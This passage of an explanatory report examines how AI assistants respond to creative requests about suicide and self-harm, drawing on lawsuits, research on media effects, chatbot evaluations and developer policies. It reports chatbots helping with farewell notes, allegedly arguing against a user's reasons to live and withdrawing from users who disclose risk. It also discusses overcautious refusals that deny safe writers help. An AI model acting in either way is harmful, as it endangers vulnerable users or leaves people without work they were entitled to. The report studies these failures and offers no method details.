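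A language model generates each word partly based on the conversation so far, so a dark and lyrical exchange makes further dark and lyrical text more likely. Roine and colleagues give a less serious example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote that it loved the journalist Kevin Roose during a two-hour conversation. Its tone became businesslike again when he asked for help buying a rake. Someone who spends a night revising a farewell with a chatbot may never change the subject, so the chatbot's replies may stay dark.

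Roine and colleagues take no position on whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, and they acknowledge that lawyers chose the excerpts to support their case. The article attributes the pattern to training that maximises users' engagement, but the transcripts can't establish that. A model that simply tended to agree and to continue in the same style might produce similar text.

In creative requests, an assistant's tone can be dangerous even when no single sentence is. A filter for forbidden information could pass every line of a eulogy for someone who is still alive. A chatbot conversation also has nothing like a book's cover or a theater's curtain to mark where the fiction ends, and the user can't discuss it with other readers afterwards because nobody else has read it.

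### How the help could do harm

The writing may make death attractive. A lullaby is meant to calm a child who doesn't want to go to sleep, so a lullaby about dying will tend to be calming too. That may be what the woman in chemotherapy wants if she is dying. But the lullaby leaves out fear and other people's grief, which may be part of what keeps a suicidal person alive. More skilful writing would make this problem worse.

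Writing help could also lead someone who is still undecided about suicide to choose it. Many people who think about suicide also want to live, and most of those who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Gordon allegedly said he didn't want to die. Raine's worry about his parents could have been a reason to stay alive, and ChatGPT allegedly argued against treating it as one.

An editor can have a similar effect without arguing for anything. Suppose the widower's draft ends with him promising to follow his wife and then remembering that the dog needs feeding. An assistant might advise him to cut the line about the dog because it spoils the ending. The cut might improve the poem, but it would also remove the only line that suggests he will go on living.

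In the fifth case, the assistant might complete a step in the user's preparation for suicide. A user who can't find the words for a goodbye to their father may give up, or may think about him for long enough to reconsider. An assistant can supply the words in seconds. If the user thinks those words will spare the family pain, the note may also weaken one of the user's reasons for living. This is plausible, but no study has tested it directly, and an ethical test would be hard to design. Most people who die by suicide leave no note, so writing one is not a necessary step, but it may matter a great deal to someone who feels unable to die without saying goodbye.

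Finally, the assistant may act as a writing coach when the user needs someone to respond to them as a person. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside read Rottenberg's chats and told Chatterjee that ChatGPT "was responding to Sophie's request" and not necessarily to her state of mind. Virginia Tech's guidance also tells teachers to begin with the text, but to do so to learn about the student. In the passages that Roine and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT treated even a plan to die as material for a story. A user who finds this attention satisfying may also feel less need to show the writing to anyone else.

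### Evidence from news, films and songs

Researchers have studied for decades whether stories about suicide lead to more suicides. They call such a rise the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who kills himself. A meta-analysis by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2020, found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. General reporting about suicide showed no clear association with deaths, so the subject alone doesn't seem to cause the harm.

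The evidence on fiction is more disputed. In the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* (2017), a girl leaves recordings that explain her suicide. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2019) found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were about 29% higher than expected in the month after the series came out. Daniel Romer (2020) reanalysed the figures and found no clear effect on girls, the viewers most likely to identify with the heroine. Among boys, the rise had begun the month before the release.

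Stories of coping may have the opposite effect. Researchers named this effect after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up the idea of suicide when three boys remind him of another way. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in 2010 that Austrian newspaper articles about people who had considered suicide and come through it were associated with lower suicide rates afterwards. This is only a correlation, but a study of a hit song found something similar.

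The American rapper Logic released the song in 2017, with the national crisis line's phone number as its title. Its speaker begins by wanting to die and ends by wanting to live. During the 34 days when the song got the most public attention, the crisis line received about 7% more calls than expected, and there were about 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5%. The margin of error ran from 36 to 453 fewer suicides, so the benefit may have been much smaller. The finding is still relevant to the 16-year-old because it suggests that a song can express serious despair without doing harm and may even help some listeners.

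Randomised trials give firmer evidence about cause, though they measure suicidal thoughts rather than deaths. Franz and colleagues (2022) recruited 528 adults with suicidal thoughts. Half read a first-person account of suicidal thoughts each day for two weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. The readers reported less desire to die than those on the waiting list, apparently in part because they felt that others shared their experience and became more optimistic. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, which may have exaggerated the difference. A 2022 meta-analysis of trials of recovery stories found that the stories reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people, with an effect size of about 0.2. With an effect of that size, a reader would do better than someone in the control group about 56 times in 100.

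These studies give some support to the worry about making death attractive. They suggest that how a story treats suicide matters more than whether it mentions it. They provide much less evidence about the other possible harms, because participants read, watched or listened to finished works rather than getting help with writing a farewell.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's text would have a stronger or weaker effect than a published story. A lullaby based on someone's favourite childhood book is far more personal than a newspaper article, but it doesn't report the death of someone they admire. The studies also don't justify adding a hopeful ending to the chemotherapy poem when its author hasn't asked for one. Part of the benefit in Franz and colleagues' trial seems to have come from knowing that others had been through the same thing, and a survivor invented by an AI wouldn't give the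 poem's author that knowledge.

### What the three cases cannot show

These cases became public because someone died, so they can't show how often writing help precedes a death, or how often someone asks for a goodbye poem, gets one and is still alive a year later. Nobody counts the people who used an assistant to write about wanting to die and felt better for it. Reiley herself told RNZ that AI could be a powerful therapeutic tool with the right safeguards.

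Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if it had no influence on them. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 90,000 suicides a year among a billion users. The true number will differ, because users' ages and countries don't match the world's. But if conversations with ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by only 1%, there would be about 900 more or fewer deaths a year, and we couldn't tell which from a few dozen lawsuits.

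Nobody knows what would have happened to these three people without a chatbot. Rottenberg might have written her letter alone, or shown a draft to her best friend. If OpenAI is right that Raine had been suicidal for years, he might have been in danger anyway, but safeguards exist for users like him. Gordon and Raine were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so their conversations are weak evidence of how a newer model would behave.

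We can judge an assistant's conduct without knowing whether it changed the outcome. Writing a suicide note for someone who asks for one is a serious failure even if the person would have died anyway, just as a doctor can be negligent towards a patient who had little chance of recovery.

### A dying patient's goodbye

Suppose the woman in chemotherapy learns that her treatment has failed and asks for a goodbye poem to her sister and father. Her poem could match the one in the fifth case word for word, but she isn't preparing to kill herself, and the poem may be one of the last things she can give them.

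Some hospitals and hospices offer help with this kind of writing. In dignity therapy, developed by the psychiatrist Harvey Max Chochinov, a therapist records what a dying patient most wants to say, edits the transcript with them and gives them a document to leave to their family. Chochinov and colleagues (2011) tested the therapy in a trial with 441 patients. It did not reduce distress significantly more than ordinary palliative care or another form of support, but patients who received it were more likely to say that it had helped them and would help their families.

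Her illness doesn't rule out a risk of suicide, since people with cancer have a higher suicide rate than the general population. But her request differs from the fifth case because the cancer is expected to kill her and she has said nothing about hastening her death. An assistant that refused every farewell to a named relative would refuse hers too, and she may have only a few weeks left to write it.

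## What harm can come from refusing or answering with a hotline number?

An assistant that refuses or answers a poem with a hotline number can deny help to a writer who is safe and leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to. This harm is harder to document than the deaths of Rottenberg, Gordon and Raine, because someone who closes the app after a refusal leaves a short transcript and no explanation. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and simulated conversations, and almost none of it concerns creative writing. Crisis lines seem to help people who contact them, but few people appear to contact one because software suggested it.

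### Four responses that people often lump together

An assistant can refuse the task, or drop it and talk about the user's safety. It can also do the task and add a helpline number, or do the task while the app shows a crisis banner beside the reply. Some of these responses harm the user much more than others, though people may call any of them a safety response.

Refusal does the most harm to writers who are not at risk. The widower loses help with editing his elegy, and he may also conclude that he shouldn't mention grief like his. In the fifth case, the assistant is right to refuse the goodbye poem, but stopping there is dangerous, because a one-line refusal also ends the conversation with a user who has said they see no way to go on.

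When an assistant stops the task to ask how the user is, the harm depends on whether it returns to the task afterward. The widower could answer a question about his line in ten seconds and go back to his third stanza. For somebody in danger, a direct question may be the most useful response. But the song may be the only way the 16-year-old can talk about cutting, and an assistant that sets it aside too early could end the only conversation about cutting they were willing to have.

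A helpline number under a finished chapter does the novelist very little harm. The woman in chemotherapy might mind it more, since it suggests that the assistant read her poem as a suicide threat. If the writer is in danger, adding a number doesn't undo any harm done by the full answer, such as a goodbye poem. A banner doesn't undo that harm either, and although it interrupts a safe writer less than a number in the reply does, a person in danger can ignore it more easily.

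### The Sentio study

Many tests of chatbots score a single reply, but Judd, Vaz and colleagues followed whole conversations for *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. The researchers came from Sentio University, which trains therapists, and UL Research Institutes. Both organisations paid for the work, according to Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*.

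The researchers took seven risk factors from Franklin and colleagues' meta-analysis: past psychiatric hospitalization, suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts and non-suicidal self-injury, along with stressful events, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. They wrote statements expressing these factors and arranged them in five random orders, each representing a fictional client. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played the clients in guided sessions of about 90 minutes. They put each statement into their own words, sent it to the chatbot and marked the reply before sending the next. Together they marked 829 replies.

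The researchers checked whether each reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out to someone, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the client to keep talking about the problem. The chatbot nearly always showed empathy and encouraged reaching out. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies but invited the client to keep talking in only 14%.

Invitations became rarer as the clients disclosed more. When a client mentioned past self-injury in the seventh message, the researchers estimated a 0.8% chance of an invitation, about a sixth of what it would have been in the first message. Meanwhile, the chatbot became more likely to name the risk. At the start, it did so about 85% of the time after a disclosure of self-injury, but 27% of the time after a disclosure of past suicidal thoughts. If the 16-year-old had told this chatbot about cutting,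 it would probably have named the problem, said something kind and suggested talking to someone, without asking to hear more.

Judd and colleagues worry that people who have just confided something may feel dismissed or abandoned by such a reply. The worry is reasonable, but the study can't fully show that the disclosures caused the chatbot to stop inviting people to continue. Each message added one risk factor, so the number of disclosures always matched the length of the conversation, and no therapist held a seven-message conversation about something harmless for comparison. The chatbot might respond the same way in any long exchange. The study also used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and therapists playing a role can't show how real users would feel.

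The study tested only one model, OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025. The model performed about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic tests, so it is well behind today's leading assistants. Judd and colleagues chose it because its training data and code are public, which lets other researchers look for the cause of its behaviour.

### What has changed since

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested 17 newer chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, running 2,550 conversations from a fixed script. The opening statements ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in the first reply.

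The scripted user then declined the help, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user kept refusing, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot recommended help, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots behaved almost identically until the user's first refusal, but differed widely afterward.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help, % of replies | Asked about safety, % of replies | Offered to keep talking, % of replies | Still recommending help after ten refusals, % of conversations |
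|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 26.0 |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2 | 83.5 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The first three columns cover only replies sent after the user had declined help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral the first time the user declined, which ended that part of the script, so its figures are based on about one reply per conversation.

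Fourteen of these 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in more than 80% of their replies, while OLMo-2-32b rarely offered. The comparison isn't exact, because the scripted user had just asked to keep talking, whereas Judd and colleagues' clients only disclosed things. Still, the typical fault no longer seems to be withdrawing from anyone who mentions suicide.

The other three, two versions of Gemini Flash and Grok 4.7, came closest to answering with a hotline number and little else. Someone who kept telling Gemini 3.7 Flash that they didn't want to call anyone would have received the same advice repeatedly and hardly ever been asked whether they were safe. Across all the chatbots, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked why the user was reluctant to seek it, although courses that teach the public to help suicidal people treat that question as central.

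Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which is a different weakness. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, since nobody has tested which approach gets more people to accept help. They tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, and their scripted user never asked for a poem.

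### What users say about safety messages

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people about using AI chatbots for their mental health. The participants had largely positive experiences, and some described the chatbot as an emotional sanctuary, but they also wanted better safety guardrails. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself harm someone who has come to rely on a chatbot as a sanctuary. The paper calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" but does not measure it.

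Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced refusals themselves. Participants rated the effects of refusals in described scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the middle of the scale. The scenarios came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so typical refusals might have scored better.

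The interviews suggest why an average is of little use. One woman felt shame the first time a chatbot told her it couldn't discuss something. But she came to prefer an open refusal to a polite change of subject, which she called "camouflage", because she could at least tell when she had been refused. A man who mentioned ageing and alcohol felt infantilised when his chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do.

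Another man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which may have made the advice easier to take. A third participant also came to accept a refusal, but still felt that nobody could help.

One professional said that a bare crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them", and another said that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. The professionals generally favoured referral anyway, because they considered a chatbot's own attempts at crisis support too unpredictable. Tang and colleagues count both outright refusals and changes of subject as refusals, so we can't tell from their results which does more harm.

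*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 60% took a constructive step, such as using a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One person, who wrote that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", grew frustrated and went to sleep.

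The referrals didn't necessarily fail 53 times. Only four of the respondents had turned to AI while actively thinking of suicide, and many of the others were dealing with a break-up or a family quarrel. The survey also recruited people who already used AI in a crisis, and most of them were satisfied with it.

### Writers whose dark work an assistant declined

There appears to be no published study of writers whose poems or stories about suicide, self-harm or grief an assistant refused to work on. The closest research is about other kinds of dark material. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), emerging writers got moralising responses or refusals from models, and one complained that every story ended with a moral. Comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) couldn't use language models for much of their material, including dark humour. One explained that deciding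 a joke is too offensive is part of writing it, and that the software made that decision before the writer could explore.

That complaint would apply to an elegy too. The widower may need to write the line about following his wife to find out that he doesn't mean it. If the assistant rejects the line first, he learns only that it is forbidden.

A refusal could conceivably help a writer. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) showed 22 creative writers refusals of harmless requests, in the hope of making them think about how much they relied on AI. That might be worthwhile for a poet who accepts a chatbot's phrases too readily. But a refusal that sends writers back to their own words is very different from one that treats their subject as dangerous, and the study didn't use requests that a safety filter would normally stop.

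A refusal deprives the widower of help with something he wanted to make, at a time when he may have few people to ask. The loss is limited, since he can still write without an assistant.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Early chat models could refuse almost anything that mentioned suicide. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), researchers asked models to label texts by the kind of harmful content they contained. One model declined to label a text about suicide and offered the researchers a crisis line.

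XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues released the same year, measures this fault. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that a model refuses. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. The researchers sorted replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

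The method works because everybody agrees that stopping a program is harmless. Nobody can label the widower's elegy in the same way, because whether it is safe to treat it as only a poem depends on the widower. A benchmark that labeled every elegy "safe" would reward an assistant for ignoring the few that are not.

Refusals are also hard to count accurately. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat given texts and searched the replies for stock refusal phrases. This method takes few resources and makes it possible to track a model over months. But on creative requests, a phrase list could miss a reply that gently changes the subject, and might count a poem as a refusal because its speaker says "I'm sorry, I can't".

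Such counts also don't separate the four responses well. An elegy with a hotline number underneath would usually count as compliance, and a test that sends prompts straight to the model would miss a crisis banner. Tang and colleagues add that most benchmarks score a single reply, whereas users judge a refusal partly by how warm the chatbot was beforehand and what it does next. Some tests measure the opposite fault. DistressBench, for example, marks models down for not referring people to help.

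A fairer test might place the same elegy in conversations with different histories and score each reply separately for its help with the writing and its attention to danger. Evaluators would then notice if a model improved one score by neglecting the other.

### Do crisis lines help?

The case for giving out a hotline number depends partly on whether calling helps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, 16 of them about support by phone or text. People consistently had less distress and fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The exception was an online peer-support forum, where 35% felt better after using it, 12% felt worse and most of the rest noticed no change.

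Many of these studies only compared the start of a call with its end, so some callers might have improved anyway. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, an earlier review, found only two randomised trials of crisis lines, and only one measured longer-term effects.

The United States replaced its national crisis line's ten-digit number with 988 in July 2022. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that suicides among young people were then 11% lower than expected from earlier trends, or nearly 4,400 fewer by the end of 2024. *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (AJMC, 2026), which gives the age range as 15 to 34, reports a fall of 18.2% in the states where answered calls grew most and 10.6% in those with low uptake. The difference suggests that the line saved lives, but the 10.6% fall where relatively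 few extra people called suggests that something else was also reducing suicides.

### Who contacts them, and who doesn't

The 988 lifeline received 3.7 million contacts in 2022 and 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. Yet *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 national survey in which only 6% of people with serious recent distress had used 988 for themselves.

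About two in five American adults worry that contacting 988 could bring the police, a forced stay in hospital, a bill they can't pay, or other people finding out. The first two fears have some basis. If a counsellor believes someone is in imminent danger and can't calm the situation or agree with them on a less intrusive step, the rules require an emergency intervention. Aubel and colleagues note that these interventions are infrequent but can involve the police and can happen without the person's consent. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said 988 had checked her location when she used it, and she now considered the service of very limited use to her.

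An assistant could therefore say more than "call 988", such as explaining what usually happens on a call or mentioning a text line. But it is uncertain whether a better message gets more people to call. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on the Dutch helpline's website. About 3,800 people a month take the site's self-test for suicidal thoughts. Some 70% of them score as severe, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

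The researchers recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who didn't expect to contact the helpline, and asked them why. The most common answer, from about 27% of those who finished the trial, was that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then got a message that addressed their own reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half got general advice. At the end, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked a link to the helpline, so tailoring the message made no clear difference to clicks. However, people who got the tailored message said they were somewhat more likely to contact the helpline later.

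A third is a high proportion for people who had been so reluctant. It may have helped that everyone in the trial had to choose between a button for the helpline and a button to exit. But the people who dropped out were presumably less willing, and if all of them are counted as not clicking, the share falls to about 22%. Clicking the link also doesn't mean that someone spoke to a counsellor.

In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, a study of an automated tool for phones, no participant said in the follow-up survey that they had used a crisis resource after engaging with the tool, and daily surveys recorded only three uses. The main reasons for not using one were that people didn't think it would help or had handled things on their own. Yet they opened a resource from the app's permanent list 199 times, so a number that stays available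 in an app may be of some use to people who aren't ready to call.

People often don't follow up on referrals, even when trained staff make them. In one study covered by *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, 41.9% of callers whom crisis-line staff had referred to health care followed up. An assistant shouldn't treat a hotline number as help that the user has already received, but it should still include the number when someone is in danger, because doing so takes little effort and the few who call may benefit a great deal.

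### Do refusals teach people to hide distress?

Critics of refusals also often argue that someone who writes honestly about their distress and gets a hotline number in reply will leave the distress out next time. If so, each false alarm would make it harder to notice if that person is later in danger.

The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A therapist told Tang and colleagues that after she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client may decide not to tell her anything again for fear that she will call the police. Pupils who know about monitoring software also change what they write. But in both situations the person faces a visit from someone with authority over them, which deters people much more strongly than an unwelcome chatbot reply.

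One participant in the same study moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after several refusals. She may have told Gemini everything she had told ChatGPT, so her move doesn't show that she began hiding things. The company behind ChatGPT would still lose whatever it had learned about her.

People also disguise their distress without having been refused. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents wanted to know about their own condition but asked a chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. Shame or habit could explain that. Refusals also don't always lead to concealment. ChatGPT twice declined to write Rottenberg's letter, and she still didn't present it as fiction.

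The claim remains a conjecture because nobody seems to have tested it directly. Nepal and colleagues' study used a fixed script, which didn't change in response to the replies it got. A direct test would randomly assign volunteers to an assistant that refuses dark creative requests or to one that helps with them, then compare what they disclose over the following weeks.

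## What do developers' rules and the law require?

Developers generally let their assistants write fiction about suicide for adults, but they give little guidance on how to respond to a poem that might be about the user. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but neither state's law mentions poems or stories. A company could follow all these rules and still not know how its assistant should respond to a widower's elegy.

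### Anthropic's banner and Claude's replies

Anthropic's crisis banner appears for fiction about suicide as well as for users who may be at risk. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm extends this to other media, so the 16-year-old's song should trigger the banner too.

The protocol gives much less guidance on what Claude should write. Claude should respond with empathy and encourage people to seek human support, and Anthropic commits to preventing content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm. A chapter in which a character dies does not necessarily promote or facilitate them. For its tests, Anthropic classes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous, between clearly dangerous and clearly harmless requests.

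Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detail. The version dated 1 September 2026 states that Claude is happy to write about fictional characters. A separate section on wellbeing prohibits Claude from creating content that would support or reinforce self-destructive behaviour, even on request. That section doesn't mention fiction, so Claude has to work out which instruction governs the 16-year-old's song. Suppose the speaker in the chorus finds relief in cutting. Claude must never tell someone that self-harm helps them, even if they say so first. A teenager who cuts might take the speaker's line as Claude's agreement, even though it isn't Claude's own opinion.

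Some of the other instructions suit the five cases well. Claude should avoid making claims about a user's state of mind, which should stop it from announcing that the widower is suicidal. In ambiguous cases it should try to make sure the person is approaching things in a healthy way, which gives it a reason to ask the widower about the line. It should also watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, as in the fifth case.

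Anthropic also instructs Claude to respect a user's wish when they seem ready to end the conversation, and not ask them to stay, presumably to keep Claude from clinging to users. Following this instruction is polite to the novelist. But it could do harm in the fifth case, where the user might sign off by thanking Claude for everything, and Anthropic makes no exception for that.

The prompt also treats questions differently from creative requests. When someone asks about suicide for information or research, Claude should add a note offering to help them find support. The novelist would get that note after asking how an inquest works, but might not get it with the chapter. The prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic can send Claude when a classifier fires or another condition is met, and none of their names refers to suicide or self-harm. Claude may therefore write its reply without knowing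 that the user can see a crisis banner.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. It lists refusing to engage with fiction among the familiar faults of an over-cautious assistant. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best reply for the group as a whole. Most people sending the elegy would be mourners who want an editor, and a few would be thinking of suicide. A reply that edits the poem and asks about the line would serve both groups fairly well.

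Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, so the 16-year-old shouldn't be using it. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A teenager who gives their age to get the right tone for a chorus could lose their account and the only conversation they were having about cutting.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

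OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor app developers can switch off, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI (2025) made its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm a hard rule in the October version of the Spec. The rule also covers indirect statements, such as a remark that everyone would be better off if the user went away, when the context strongly suggests a credible risk. A single line in an elegy probably doesn't meet that standard, but the goodbye poem probably does because of the user's earlier remark.

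The examples under the rule are plain requests for information, not poems or stories. Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI tells the model to go along with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. That instruction appears in a passage about opinions, so it covers a narrator's political views but doesn't settle whether the model should write a suicide scene.

OpenAI also lets the model translate, paraphrase or correct restricted material that a user has supplied, on the grounds that someone who already has a text gains little from a tidier copy. This makes sense for dangerous information, but less so for a farewell note, where better wording may be what the user needs to finish it. This version of the Spec doesn't extend the exception to its self-harm rule, so a request to edit a suicide note, such as Rottenberg may have made, gets no more latitude than a request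 to write one.

OpenAI also set a default for conversations about mental health. The model should help the user feel heard, avoid judging them, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. Refusing without saying anything else would break that default, even in the fifth case, where the model is right to refuse the poem.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed fiction more directly in a September 2025 post about teenagers, freedom and privacy. He wrote that ChatGPT should help adults who want help with a story that depicts a suicide, but that the company would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting".

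OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging offline support, treating them neither as small children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. It calls for extra care in areas including self-harm, suicide and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The announcement has no rule about self-harm in fiction, and accounts of the principles themselves differ. According to SQ Magazine, the limits on self-harm and other risky subjects apply even to prompts framed as fictional or educational. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* mentions fiction only in connection with romantic and sexual role-play.

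Altman's post supports the stricter reading. If ChatGPT follows that reading, the 16-year-old will get less help than an adult who brings the same lyrics. A strict version of the rule would also stop ChatGPT from helping a teenager write a song like Logic's, which seems to have led more people to call a crisis line. Some adults will come under the teenage rules too, because OpenAI planned to apply them to anyone whose age it wasn't confident of, until they proved they were adults. A novelist whose account looks like a teenager's might have to verify their age to get the chapter.

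On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. This could help in the fifth case, especially if the user revealed their despair in a different chat.

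The new version may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found them similar. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. He also quotes a passage that warns the model against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. This is a good reason to ask the chemotherapy poem's author what she means by "let go".

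The Spec is partly a target, because OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead and acknowledges that training may lag behind. It covers only the model, not other parts of the system such as monitoring, so users can't learn from it when a human might read their poems.

### Training for a safe partial answer

Older safety training mostly taught models either to answer fully or to refuse. OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions with GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. This method trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a partial or general answer.

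OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method. During training, a grader scores each practice answer for safety and helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. The example below shows how that might work, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Practice answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
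| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Useful answer without the dangerous detail | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Training makes answers with high rewards more likely, so the model learns to give the third kind of answer. An answer that declines the task can also earn credit for helpfulness if it offers the user something safe and useful instead.

The method suits the novelist's request. ChatGPT could write the chapter, including the character's state of mind and the family's grief, but leave out how the character died. The method is less useful for the widower's elegy, which contains no dangerous detail.

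In the fifth case, every line of the goodbye poem might be harmless on its own. A grader who saw only the poem would probably give it full marks for safety, and the model would learn to write poems like it. To recognize the risk, the grader would have to read the user's earlier remark and understand what the poem might be for. How well the method works on creative requests therefore depends on how much of the conversation the grader considers.

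### Google and Character.AI

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars people from using its tools to facilitate self-harm, but Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific reasons. The policy covers what users may do, so it gives Gemini little guidance on how to respond to the widower's third stanza.

In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, replaced open-ended chats for users under 18 with guided interactive stories. It evidently considered unscripted conversation more dangerous than fiction itself. OpenAI's stricter rule for teenagers does almost the reverse, letting them chat freely but limiting the subjects they can write about.

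Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree that an assistant shouldn't help a user harm themselves, and all three allow some fiction. None seems to have published a specific rule on farewell texts. An assistant has to infer one from general bans on facilitating self-harm, which is easy when a user asks for a suicide note but harder when they ask only for a few warm lines to a sister.

### When someone at the company steps in

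In August 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and it could refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

A month later OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who had linked their account to their teenager's. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. Altman wrote that if the company could not reach a suicidal teenager's parents, it would contact the authorities when harm was imminent. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering letting adult users choose someone in advance for ChatGPT to contact in a severe case.

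Software therefore selects the conversations, and a person decides whether to alert anyone. OpenAI's announcements don't exempt creative writing, so the 16-year-old's song could reach a human reviewer and then their parents. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation has more context than software that reacts to a phrase in a school essay, but can't ask the teenager what the song means, as the police in Connecticut could. An alert could save the life of a teenager in danger, but it could also teach one who isn't to stop sharing their songs.

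Under the October 2025 Spec, the model shouldn't take such steps itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is frightened by someone lingering outside their home. The assistant should tell the user how to get help, not announce that it is calling the police.

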